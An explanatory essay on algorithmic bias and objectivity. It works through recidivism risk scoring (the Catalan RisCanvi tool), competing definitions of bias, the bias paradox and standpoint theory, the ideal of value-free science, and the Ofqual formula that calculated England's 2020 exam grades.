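# Whether AI decisions can be free of bias, and the social-constructivist critique of objectivity

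## How an automated decision is made and where human choices enter

Courts, banks, employers and welfare offices use computer programs to rank people, flag some for attention and recommend what should happen to them. Many of these programs use machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past examples, whereas older software followed a rule written by a programmer. The public is divided on whether such programs are fairer than the officials they assist. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, which the philosopher Johnson cites in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, 40% of respondents thought that programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought they would always reflect people's biases.

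Whether the 40% could be right depends partly on what "bias" and "objective" mean. Bias here means a systematic departure from a stated norm, such as accuracy or equal treatment, while "objective" can refer to several different ideals. The answer also depends on an older argument about knowledge in general. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether anyone can draw conclusions from evidence without relying on moral or political values, and social constructivists hold that some facts, categories or standards exist only because of what particular societies happen to do. Both arguments apply to automated decisions at specific points, which one example can show.

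### From a question to a score

Suppose that a prison service wants to give its parole board a score for how likely each prisoner is to reoffend after release. Prisons in Catalonia have used a very similar tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi using the records of 17,542 releases.

The service first has to decide what to predict. Reoffending could mean any offence or only a violent one, within one year or within ten. The service could also have used the same files to build a different system, such as one that predicts which prisoners would gain most from a job placement.

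The next step is to choose the label, the recorded answer that the system learns to predict. The invented service picks "rearrested within two years", because the police already keep records of arrests and two years is a short wait. Arrest is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for reoffending. Some people reoffend unnoticed, and police arrest others who have done nothing. RisCanvi uses a stricter label. A person counts as a recidivist if, within five years of release, a court sentences them to prison and they enter it. Assigning this label still takes work, since courts are slow and a person may return to prison for a crime that came before the first sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote the legal rules into a program and had researchers at the Catalan justice department correct it until its labels matched theirs.

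Then the service collects past cases, and the label limits which cases it can use. Under a five-year label, a few people released last year already count as recidivists because they have come back, but nobody released that year can yet count as a non-recidivist. Singh and Castillo included the known recidivists from the 2015–2018 releases in their training data and left out everyone else from those years, because the alternatives they tried were less accurate. By their figures, recidivists made up about 55% of the training cases, but only 29% of the 2019 releases they used for testing. This probably helps explain why their basic models wrongly flagged 43% of the non-recidivists in the test.

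Features are the facts about each person that the system may use. RisCanvi has 43, of which 20 are fixed, such as the age at which someone first offended, and 23 can change in prison, such as level of education. The invented service decides to leave out race, but the textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many features that are each only slightly related to membership of a group can together reveal it with high accuracy. If race helped the prediction, a system without the race column may well recover the same information from postcode, schooling and work history.

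During training, a machine learning program adjusts the weight of each feature until the scores fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Developers define how to measure that fit by choosing a loss function, a formula that assigns a number to each kind of mistake. They can also impose conditions. Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score, which prison staff would expect but correlations in old records do not guarantee.

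### Counting the errors

Suppose the finished system gives each of 100 released people one of three scores, and the service then follows all of them for two years.

| Score | People | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 30%. The scores are calibrated, which means that 10% of the people with a score of 10% had the outcome, and the same holds for the 30% and 70% scores. Calibration describes the people who share a score as a group, so it doesn't show which 14 of the 20 people in the top band will return.

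To turn a score into a decision, the service needs a threshold above which it flags a person as high-risk. Here are two it might choose.

| | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the 70 not rearrested | 6 | 34 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 49% |
| Missed, out of the 30 rearrested | 16 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 53% | 13% |
| Right about | 78 people | 62 people |

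The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system missed. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without changing the model, its scores or their calibration. According to *Classification*, a threshold of one half is best when both kinds of error are equally serious, so whoever sets the threshold is making a judgment about how serious each one is.

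The figure in the bottom row, which vendors and newspapers like to quote, can mislead badly. A rule that flagged nobody would be right about 70 of these 100 people. The same is true of real cases. Of the people released in 2019, RisCanvi classified 71.5% correctly, but only 29% reoffended, so a rule that flagged nobody would have done about as well. RisCanvi's false positive rate was low, at 5.2%, but its false negative rate was 84.3%.

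Finally, an official receives the score. RisCanvi sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk, and social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff consider the risk level in their evaluations. Judges consider those evaluations when a prisoner asks for parole, and staff also use the risk levels to plan rehabilitation. The effect of an error depends on how the level is used. A false positive can mean more months in prison if it influences a parole decision, or an unnecessary course if it influences a rehabilitation plan.

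### The learning algorithm and the trained model

People use the word "algorithm" for both the learning algorithm and the trained model. The learning algorithm takes in labelled examples and returns a rule for new cases, and that rule is the trained model. In the invented example, the learning algorithm is the general procedure for fitting weights, which could also be used to predict loan defaults. The trained model is the particular set of weights used to score prisoners.

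Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* illustrates the difference with a 1989 system that read handwritten digits. Its learning algorithm consisted of a neural network (a large adjustable formula) and a standard method for adjusting it. The examples came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. With envelopes from another country, the same learning algorithm would have produced a different model, which might have read sevens from Buffalo badly.

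Disputes about values go wrong when people confuse a learning algorithm with the trained model it produces. Sterkenburg finds that the philosopher Justin Biddle uses "algorithm" for both, and that Johnson doesn't specify which she means. A charge of unequal error rates is about a trained model, since a learning algorithm has no error rates until someone gives it data. The claim that no machine can learn without prior assumptions is about the learning algorithm. The distinction is slightly blurred because developers can write a fairness requirement into the loss function, where it shapes the learning itself.

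The data and the learning method do not always determine a single model. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of the best their search had found, and whose error rates differed between groups to a similar degree. Any of the 78 was a reasonable candidate for use. All of them agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. For the rest, at least one model gave a different answer, so the verdict depended on which model the prison service installed. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, citing both the accuracy of this approach and the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

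### How a language model differs

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also starts from examples, in this case ordinary text. Rehak (2025) describes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* how the program computes a very likely next word from what the user has typed, adds that word to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. In the first phase of training, the label is the word that came next in an existing document, so there is no two-year wait for an outcome, but people still have to choose the documents.

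In a second phase of training, people grade or compare the model's answers, usually under guidelines the developer has written, or another model does the grading. Further training then makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. The label in this phase is somebody's judgement of what a good answer is. Each time someone uses the system, the developer or a business customer can also put written instructions before the user's words, for example about tone or subjects to avoid. These instructions change the answers but not the trained model.

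A parole board could paste a prisoner's file into a chatbot, ask for the percentage chance that the prisoner will reoffend, and get an answer. But unless someone had trained the model on records of reoffending, the number would not be a prediction of any particular label, and nobody would know the model's error rates until it was tested on people whose later history was on record.

### Six stages at which developers choose

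Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argued that machine-learning systems are value-laden in much the way that human decisions are, because developers have to make trade-offs that reflect values. A choice is value-laden if moral, social, political or practical values are among the reasons for it. Biddle lists at least six stages at which developers face such choices. The list, which Sterkenburg quotes, is applied below to scores for reoffending.

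1. *Problem identification and framing.* The prison service chose to predict arrests, when it could have predicted who would benefit from help.
2. *Data decisions and model competencies.* Developers choose the cases, and with them the people for whom the model will work well. Women account for only 655 of the 17,542 Catalan releases, so a model could fail badly for women and its overall accuracy would hardly move.
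3. *Accuracy and explainability.* An outside audit recommended replacing RisCanvi with a method that combines many decision trees and is hard for a person to follow. Singh and Castillo got about the same accuracy from a points system with whole-number weights. The trade-off was small in this case, though it need not be elsewhere.
4. *Conceptions of fairness.* Singh and Castillo chose to shrink the largest gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They could have aimed instead at flagging an equal share of each group, which is a different goal and would have led to different models.
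5. *Choices of outputs.* The system can show a percentage, a risk level, or a plain yes or no. An official who reads "high" cannot tell a score just over the line from one near certainty.
6. *Transparency and opacity in deployment.* Someone decides whether prisoners and their lawyers may see how the score works. Biddle examines a court case on this point, *State v. Loomis*, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in 2016 on the use of a company's proprietary score in sentencing.

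The list covers only developers' choices, so it leaves out the official who reads the score and acts on it. It also identifies where values can enter without proving that they must. In one sense they trivially must, because somebody decided to build the system for reasons that were not purely scientific, and every later choice follows from that decision. Sterkenburg sets this sense aside as uninteresting and asks whether a developer who picks one model over another because it predicts better has any moral or political value among the reasons for that choice.

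### Three readings of the question

Johnson distinguishes three things people may mean when they ask whether algorithms are value-free. One is whether the whole process is free of human values, on the view that the data are just facts and the algorithm is just mathematics. Johnson considers this obviously false because the data reflect unjust social patterns. The prison example supports her, since arrest records depend partly on where the police looked.

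Or they may accept that the data are marked in this way and ask whether the engineers who design these systems in fact keep their own values, and their employers' interests, out of the design. This is a question about conduct that can be answered case by case with evidence, and the answer may differ between a justice department and a company under pressure to make a profit. Finding that particular engineers did not keep them out would show only that those engineers failed, not that the task is impossible.

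Johnson asks whether even an ideal engineer, immune to money and self-interest, could produce a value-free algorithm. This is a philosophical question that no survey of existing systems can settle. She limits it to programs that work on real data and replace or assist human decisions affecting other people, so a toy program run on made-up numbers would not count as a counterexample. She grants that values influence which projects people take up, but she examines only the inference, the point at which someone accepts or rejects a conclusion on the evidence. The ideal engineer in the prison service would still have to choose among 78 models that fit the records about equally well, and set a threshold at 20%, 50% or somewhere else. Johnson holds that evidence and good reasoning cannot settle such choices without moral or social values.

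## What it means to call a decision biased

Even if Johnson is right that engineers cannot make such choices without relying on values, the resulting decisions need not be biased. A threshold of 20% reflects a view about how bad each kind of mistake is, and a prison service could hold that view for good reasons and apply it to everyone alike. Whether its decisions are biased depends on what they should have been.

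Much of the debate about biased computers goes back to a definition that treats bias as wrong. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Stinson explains in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) that they distinguished this meaning from the neutral one statisticians use. People arguing about algorithms still switch between the two, and several other meanings are also in use.

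### Five uses of the word

Statisticians use "bias" for the part of an error that does not average out. The bias of an estimate is its average over many repeated samples minus the true value. Suppose a small prison has released ten people and its long-run reoffending rate is 40%. The share of the ten who reoffend is an unbiased estimate of that rate because, over many groups of ten, the overestimates and underestimates average to zero. It is still a poor estimate, typically off by about 15 percentage points.

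An analyst could instead take the midpoint between that share and a national rate of 30%. The midpoint averages 35%, so it has a bias of minus five points, but its typical error is only about nine points because it scatters half as widely as the raw share. The expected squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. If the prison's true rate had been 70%, the midpoint would have done worse than the raw share. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, cite this tradeoff between bias and variance as a good reason to sometimes prefer a biased estimator.

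In machine learning, inductive bias means the assumptions that let a learning algorithm go beyond its data. The term implies no blame. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that an algorithm without such assumptions could not generalise. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares them to the assumption in human vision that light comes from above. A shaded disc printed on paper could equally depict a bump or a hollow, and this assumption determines which one people see.

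The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "cognitive biases" for systematic errors of judgement, such as those people make when they judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer replied that such shortcuts often serve people as well as slower methods do, so psychologists may disagree about whether a particular habit is an error or good sense.

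In most public complaints, "bias" has one of the remaining two meanings, unfair treatment of a group or political slant. A system can have either without being inaccurate. A chatbot might get every fact right and still favour one party through the facts it leaves out.

### Departure from a norm

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly tried to cover most of these uses with one account, which treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" rules out random error, so a referee who awards fouls haphazardly is incompetent but not biased. A bent coin departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but calling it biased is not a criticism, as it is for a judge who favours one ethnic group and so departs from a norm that binds judges. The account also helps explain why people find bias more readily in others than in themselves, since they check their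 own conduct against norms they already accept.

Some systematic departures do not look like bias, however. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the player with the ball in a collision, even when the defender has stepped into his path. He does this to both teams equally often, so he breaks the rules systematically but favours nobody. Kelly concedes that his account counts some odd cases as bias, such as a person who always makes the same slip in long division. He replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use and may depart from ordinary speech at the margins. The reviewer answers that the account also counts systematic errors of logic as bias, which is a serious departure from ordinary speech.

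The reviewer seems right about ordinary speech. A program that always misreads the digit seven is biased relative to accuracy, but it is not biased *against* anyone. Calling a program biased against someone requires a further norm, that like cases be treated alike, which Kelly calls symmetry. Most disputes about unfair algorithms are about which cases are alike. A defence lawyer may see two prisoners with the same record but different postcodes as alike, while a statistician may see them as different.

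A norm can also apply to a procedure or to its result. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) describes an imaginary city whose population happens to mirror that of the United States perfectly. Sampling only that city would be a biased way to study the country, although the sample itself would be unbiased.

Danks and London had already treated algorithms much as Kelly does, but they use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the United States. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. The percentages don't show whether either deviates from a moral norm, because that depends on what the right distribution of jobs would be and why the actual one differs.

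### Where the departure comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Pre-existing bias is present in society, or in the designers, before anyone builds the system. Technical bias comes from the design, as when a small screen hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears in use, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

Stinson doubts that these categories are fine enough. Street Bump was a phone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to the office that allocated road repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. The bias could be pre-existing, because wealth was already unequal, technical, because the app ran only on certain phones, or emergent, because the users were not the ones the designers had expected.

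Danks and London instead classify bias by the stage at which the deviation enters. If a self-driving car is intended for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh, its training data are biased, though the same data may be unbiased for a car used only in Pittsburgh. Developers can also let a program use information that the law forbids it to use, or give it a statistically biased method. Bias can also enter during use, when someone takes the car to Britain, where people drive on the left, or misreads an output, such as by taking a statistical association for a cause. Danks and London admit that the boundaries between these stages are unclear. Even so, their scheme is more useful to someone who has to repair the system, because new data won't help if officials are misreading the score.

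### Three hard cases

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, consider universities that predict which students will succeed. If racism at a university has held back minority students, an ordinary learning algorithm will predict a lower chance of success for such students, and the prediction may be correct. The model is unbiased if bias is measured by accuracy. If the university rejects applicants because of the prediction, it penalizes them for its own racism, which violates any plausible norm of fair treatment. If it uses the prediction to offer extra tutoring, the students may benefit. Fazelpour and Danks conclude that bias depends on more than the code, and that the same program could be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

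A deliberate distortion can offset bad data. Suppose the same share of released prisoners reoffend in two districts, but the police detect 80% of reoffenders in one and 40% in the other.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 30 | 30 |
| Appear in police records | 24 | 12 |
| Rate learned from the records | 24% | 12% |
| Rate after dividing by the share detected | 30% | 30% |

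A model that reproduced the records would be perfectly calibrated for the label "appears in police records", and it would make people from the north look twice as dangerous. The corrected model's predictions are systematically too high when measured against that label, but accurate for reoffending. Danks and London describe this kind of correction, in which one bias cancels another, and note that it requires knowing what is wrong with the data. Here an analyst would need to know the two detection rates, which cannot be determined from the police records.

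They also discuss a more contentious version. Developers of a system that allocates health care might train it on data showing the population as it ought to be, because the system's decisions will help shape the future population. Such a model deliberately departs from the facts to meet a moral norm. In the case of the two districts, by contrast, the correction improves accuracy, so even someone with no interest in fairness would want it.

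A system that is given no data on race can still sort people by race if it uses postcode. Johnson calls this the proxy problem, in which features that look innocent carry information about a protected trait. Even alphabetical order can be a proxy. Stinson calculated from United States census data that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and then hired teachers too slowly. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised a university exam in a room where all but one of about 80 students with names from the end of the alphabet were Asian, but this sorting disadvantaged nobody because the room was as good as the others.

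A rule against using race as an input does not apply to either episode. What happened in Toronto violates a norm against denying people a good for an arbitrary reason, but the exam does not. Postcode is harder to judge than a surname's initial because it may also carry useful information. A postcode might show how far someone lives from the nearest job centre, which could affect reoffending whatever the person's race.

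Johnson imagines an admissions officer, Dr. R, who looks only at test scores and avoids all information about gender. Johnson argues that if women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Dr. R's method could count as biased against them, since wider discrimination explains both the low scores and the rejections. One objection is that this would make almost any standard biased in an unequal society. The reply depends on whether the scores are accurate. If they underrate what women would achieve on the course, Dr. R's method fails by the norm of accuracy. If the women are less prepared, the scores are accurate, and the complaint has to rest on a norm of fair opportunity, which some people accept and others reject.

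Danks and London consider the reverse of the proxy problem. They ask whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for a trait that matters for a job when the two are correlated, nobody objects to using the trait itself, and nobody can measure it. They leave the question open.

### The bias paradox

If nobody can learn anything without bias, it's unclear on what grounds anyone can criticise bias. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, the philosopher Antony (2022) traces this difficulty to feminist scholarship of the 1980s, which showed how male dominance had distorted work in history, biology and other fields. Some feminist critics then rejected impartiality as an ideal, because every inquirer has a particular position in the world. But if impartiality is a bad ideal, it is hard to say what was wrong with men's partiality, a problem Antony calls the bias paradox.

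Her own theory of knowledge makes the problem worse. Any finite body of evidence is consistent with more than one conclusion, which philosophers call underdetermination. People choose among those conclusions using built-in preferences, such as one for simple hypotheses, and would know less without them. Learning algorithms also need assumptions, so a company accused of selling a biased model could answer that every model is biased.

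Antony replies that good and bad biases may have the same origin but lead to different results depending on the setting. A preference for simplicity is justified because inquiry that relies on it tends to succeed. Other mental habits help in some settings and mislead in others. For example, adults accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease" although very few ticks do, because people tend to generalize a striking and dangerous trait to a whole kind. This habit makes people careful around ticks, but it produces prejudice when they apply it to a religious minority after a terrorist attack. Antony treats a stake in the result as a different problem, as when a tobacco company pays for research on smoking and wants a particular answer regardless of the facts.

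Her test has difficulty with some true beliefs. Antony thinks it is probably true that most women value family over career. But giving this as the reason elite universities have few women scientists obscures the conditions that force women, but not men, to choose between the two. The mental habits behind the belief have led to a truth, so a test of whether habits lead to truth cannot condemn them. Antony says that people in an unjust society will not learn what they want to know from the patterns they notice. But what they want to know depends on their purpose, so her test still relies on a norm.

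The other reply is that a critic can establish bias by naming a standard and showing a systematic departure from it, without needing a view free of all assumptions. If a medical program misses tumours twice as often in women as in men, it departs from the standard of equal accuracy, whatever assumptions went into its training. Saying that "every model is biased" doesn't answer the complaint, because that is true of inductive bias and the complaint is about unequal errors.

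This reply has a problem, because the accused can reject the standard. Kelly counts only departures from genuine norms as bias, so a racist cannot clear himself by citing a norm of his own. But people still have to argue about which norms are genuine, and they cannot use a charge of bias as a premise in that argument.

In *The Bias Paradox*, Engqvist (2020) offers a related defence of standpoint theory, the view that knowledge depends on social position and that some positions, often those of marginalised groups, give a less distorted picture. He distinguishes reasons that fit one's other beliefs from reasons that tend to lead to the truth. In his example, loosely based on a real case, a scientist called Karl assumes that male rhesus monkeys initiate mating and spends months failing to confirm it. His colleague Josephine considers that females might initiate it, and she is right. Their social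 positions help explain which hypothesis each thought to test, but the monkeys' behaviour determines who was correct.

*Cutting Off the Branch on Which We Are Sitting* (2022) argues that standpoint theorists' solutions fail, and that repairing them implicitly brings back the neutrality these theorists claim to reject. This argument has little force against Engqvist, who openly assumes a reality independent of anyone's position, or against Antony, who keeps objectivity as an ideal and takes it to mean having no stake in how an inquiry turns out.

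### Unbiased by which norm

A claim that a model is unbiased is incomplete until someone names the norm, but it can then be true. The invented prison scores that matched the observed rates of rearrest were unbiased by the norm of calibration. A model cannot always meet every norm at once. Danks and London describe cases in which the law forbids developers to use a trait that carries information about the outcome found nowhere else in the data. The model must then either break the legal norm by using the trait or make systematic statistical errors by ignoring it. The conflict disappears if other features carry the same information, although developers then have to worry that those features act as a proxy for the trait.

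Danks and London call a bare accusation of bias uninformative, because it leaves out which norm the system departs from, by how much, and whether the departure is objectionable. Researchers often leave out the same things. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI published over ten years by four leading conferences and organisations. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Ninety-four of those 155 appeared in the most recent five years, after a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues had criticised language technology research for the same failing.

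These papers still rely on norms. A researcher who measures how much more often a model links "nurse" with women than with men has implicitly chosen a standard, perhaps an equal split or perhaps the actual share of women among nurses. The same model can be biased by one standard and unbiased by the other, and a formula contains no reason to prefer either. The papers also covered a narrow range of subjects. About 80% studied gender, 30% race or ethnicity, 21% age, 19% religion and 13% nationality. Ghosh and Wilson had excluded technical biases unrelated to human identity or opinion, such as a model's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, so these shares describe only research on social bias.

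## What objectivity means

Asking for an objective norm doesn't settle which norm a decision should meet, because "objective" is as ambiguous as "biased". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four main conceptions: faithfulness to facts, freedom from values, freedom from personal bias, and openness to criticism within a community. A decision can be objective in one of these senses but not in another, as happened in England in summer 2020, when a statistical formula graded students who had sat no exams.

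### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the Education Secretary cancelled that summer's school exams because of Covid-19. They included GCSEs, which students take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. The minister instead directed Ofqual to have grades calculated and to keep their distribution close to that of earlier years.

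Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got in each subject, and ranked all the students at their school who were taking it. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The teachers' grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A*, the top grade at A level, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

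For all but small classes, the formula ignored the grades that teachers had submitted. It started from the school's A-level results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them if this year's students had stronger or weaker GCSE results than their predecessors, and then handed out the resulting set of grades in rank order. The calculation for each grade was

P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The share of this year's students who would reach that grade if they did as well as students with similar GCSE results have done nationally is *q*, and *p* is the same figure for the past students. The weight *r* reduces the adjustment when some students' GCSE results are missing.

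In Ofqual's example, a school has 35 students, and 6.7% of its past students got an A*. The national record predicts 6.5% for this year's students and 5.2% for the earlier ones, a difference of 1.3 points. Since *r* is 0.89, the new share is 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9%. That comes to 2.8 students, which rounds to three.

| Grade | Past three years (89 students) | 2020 (35 students) | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
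| A* | 6 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 33–34 |
| U (fail) | 4 | 1 | 35 |

The student in 35th place fails because a few students at this school failed in earlier years, even if the teacher expected a D. A final adjustment to the national grade boundaries could still change the grades of students close to a boundary.

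Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England had come down by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. After four days of protest, Taylor (2020) announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

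### Faithfulness to facts

The most ambitious kind of objectivity is a true description of the world from no particular point of view. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described three steps that lead people to this idea. First, they realise that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. Second, they realise that the same things also act on one another and exist when nobody perceives them, so their real nature need not resemble how they look or feel. Third, they try to conceive of that nature independently of any viewpoint. Nagel called the result the view from nowhere, and Bernard Williams called it the absolute conception.

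Such a description would be valuable because it could settle disagreements. Yesterday's weather may have seemed hot to someone from Durham and cold to someone from Mexico, but both can accept that it was 21°C. Williams added that the absolute conception could explain both itself and the partial views. A theory of light and distance explains why a tree looks small from a hill and large from its base, while neither view explains the other.

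Nobody can step outside every viewpoint to check whether a description is right, and this was a problem even for measuring temperature. A thermometer relies on an assumption about how much a liquid or gas expands as it warms, and testing that assumption would require a thermometer already known to be correct. Mercury, air and water thermometers that agree at 0°C and 100°C give different readings in between. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early researchers settled on air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. That gave them a reliable instrument, but agreement among instruments does not prove that they measure the real temperature.

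Prediction doesn't require the view from nowhere. Grades and criminal convictions exist only because institutions define them, but a forecast of either can still be right or wrong. So for a machine, faithfulness to facts usually means accuracy about a stated outcome, which is a more modest ideal.

In 2020 the stated outcome was the result of an exam that nobody sat, so Ofqual could only test its formula on 2019, when the real results were known. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions came within one grade of the actual result, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject. These figures assume that schools rank their students correctly, but the Royal Statistical Society (2020) had warned that rankings would be uncertain, especially in the middle. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard when a single grade can decide whether a student gets a university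 place.

Ofqual was reassured that the formula predicted the exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the grade a senior examiner would have given. The comparison is fair in that exams are imprecise too, and their accuracy is also measured against another person's judgment, much as researchers judged air thermometers by other air thermometers. But the marking figures describe work that students did, while the formula's figures depend on rankings that nobody had tested.

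Individual grades posed a deeper problem, which Taylor illustrated in evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, about 200 of them will miss it in a normal year, so a formula that awards 800 As gets the total right. But without an exam, nobody can find out which 200 would have missed it, and all 1,000 can reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. The formula could describe a year group accurately and still be based on very little information about each student.

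### Fixed procedure in place of judgement

An eighteenth-century scientific illustrator would draw an ideal fruit fly that matched no actual fly. In the nineteenth century, photography seemed to offer pictures free of the illustrator's taste. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal that arose with photography, in which a fixed routine replaces personal discretion. Feinberg recounts in *The Myth of Objective Data* that scientists soon found that cameras introduce distortions of their own.

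The ideal survived because a routine is useful even when it distorts. It gives the same result whoever carries it out, so strangers can rely on it without trusting each other. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would no longer depend on political bargaining. In drug trials, random allocation prevents researchers from giving their favourite treatment to the healthiest patients.

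Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that officials adopt quantitative routines in response to distrust. Porter drew this conclusion from studying British actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers. Officials who lack the status or political support to defend a decision as their professional judgement need a calculation that outsiders can inspect. If Porter is right, an office's use of numbers may be better evidence that it is exposed to criticism than that its methods are accurate.

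The main objection to mechanical objectivity is that somebody has to design the routine. The consumer price index assumes that the basket of goods a shopper prefers is better for her, which is a contestable ethical claim. One of Feinberg's students tried to describe socks objectively by recording only what could be measured, including the circumference of the ankle opening. Leaving out how the socks felt to wear was also a judgement, and a poor one for most people who want to buy socks.

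Ofqual's formula came close to the ideal for larger classes. Two schools with identical records and rankings would get identical grades, however persuasive their head teachers were. But where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for so few people. Teachers were generous, so small classes gained, and private schools benefited in particular. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor says that Ofqual knew about this and could not find a solution. He adds that private schools would have had a larger advantage if everyone had received their teachers' grades.

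Porter's thesis fits part of what happened. Ofqual knew that its formula would treat some bright students at low-attaining schools badly, and it estimated that this would affect about 0.2% of grades. It considered adding rules to catch these cases before results day. Taylor told the MPs that Ofqual's lawyers had said this would involve arbitrary judgements that Ofqual could not justify. An office in that position finds it safer to apply a rule it knows is wrong in some cases and leave the corrections to appeals.

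Ofqual's use of numbers shielded it from criticism only briefly, though. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) records that the Education Secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" when the government cancelled exams again in 2021. But the 2020 formula had also relied on teachers, whose opinions determined every ranking. The Royal Statistical Society complained that the formula treated these opinions as free of error.

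### The value-free ideal

The value-free ideal is the claim that scientists should keep moral, social and political values out of gathering evidence and accepting conclusions. The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that they can do so, at least in principle. People often confuse the two, but someone can doubt that complete neutrality is possible and still think scientists should get as close to it as they can, as we expect of judges. It is also consistent to think neutrality is possible but undesirable.

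Neither claim covers the whole of science. Max Weber's work suggests four stages at which values might enter: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and applying it. Almost everyone agrees that values affect the first and last. The dispute is about the middle two, which is why Johnson's question of whether an algorithm could be value-free concerns only the inference.

The worst cases of politicized science support the ideal. In Nazi Germany, supporters of a politically approved "German physics" condemned relativity and much other modern physics because the inventors were Jewish. The Soviet biologist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison because his theories of inheritance conflicted with official ideology. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Longino rejects the ideal but describes its appeal fairly. People want scientists to accept theories impartially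 rather than from wishful thinking, and they fear theories that serve one group's interests over another's. They also want scientific results to hold for everyone, whatever their culture.

Critics of the neutrality thesis argue, among other things, that someone must weigh the consequences of mistakes, and that supposedly neutral criteria such as simplicity can have political effects. In a separate argument, John Dupré points out that scientists use many terms that describe and evaluate at once, such as "dangerous" when applied to a technology. He thinks that replacing these terms with neutral words loses whatever made the question matter to people. Ofqual's reports are full of such terms, including "disadvantage" and "fair".

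Longino also objects to the ideal itself. If an impartial method produces results that favour some groups over others, the ideal requires everyone to accept those results. A defender can answer that everyone should, since unwelcome facts are still true and governments can still decide what to do about them. I think that answer works if the method is impartial, but critics need to be able to check the method for values before accepting its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason for sympathy with the ideal. Nobody has a general theory of which values help inquiry and which harm it, so trying to keep them all out may be a reasonable first approximation.

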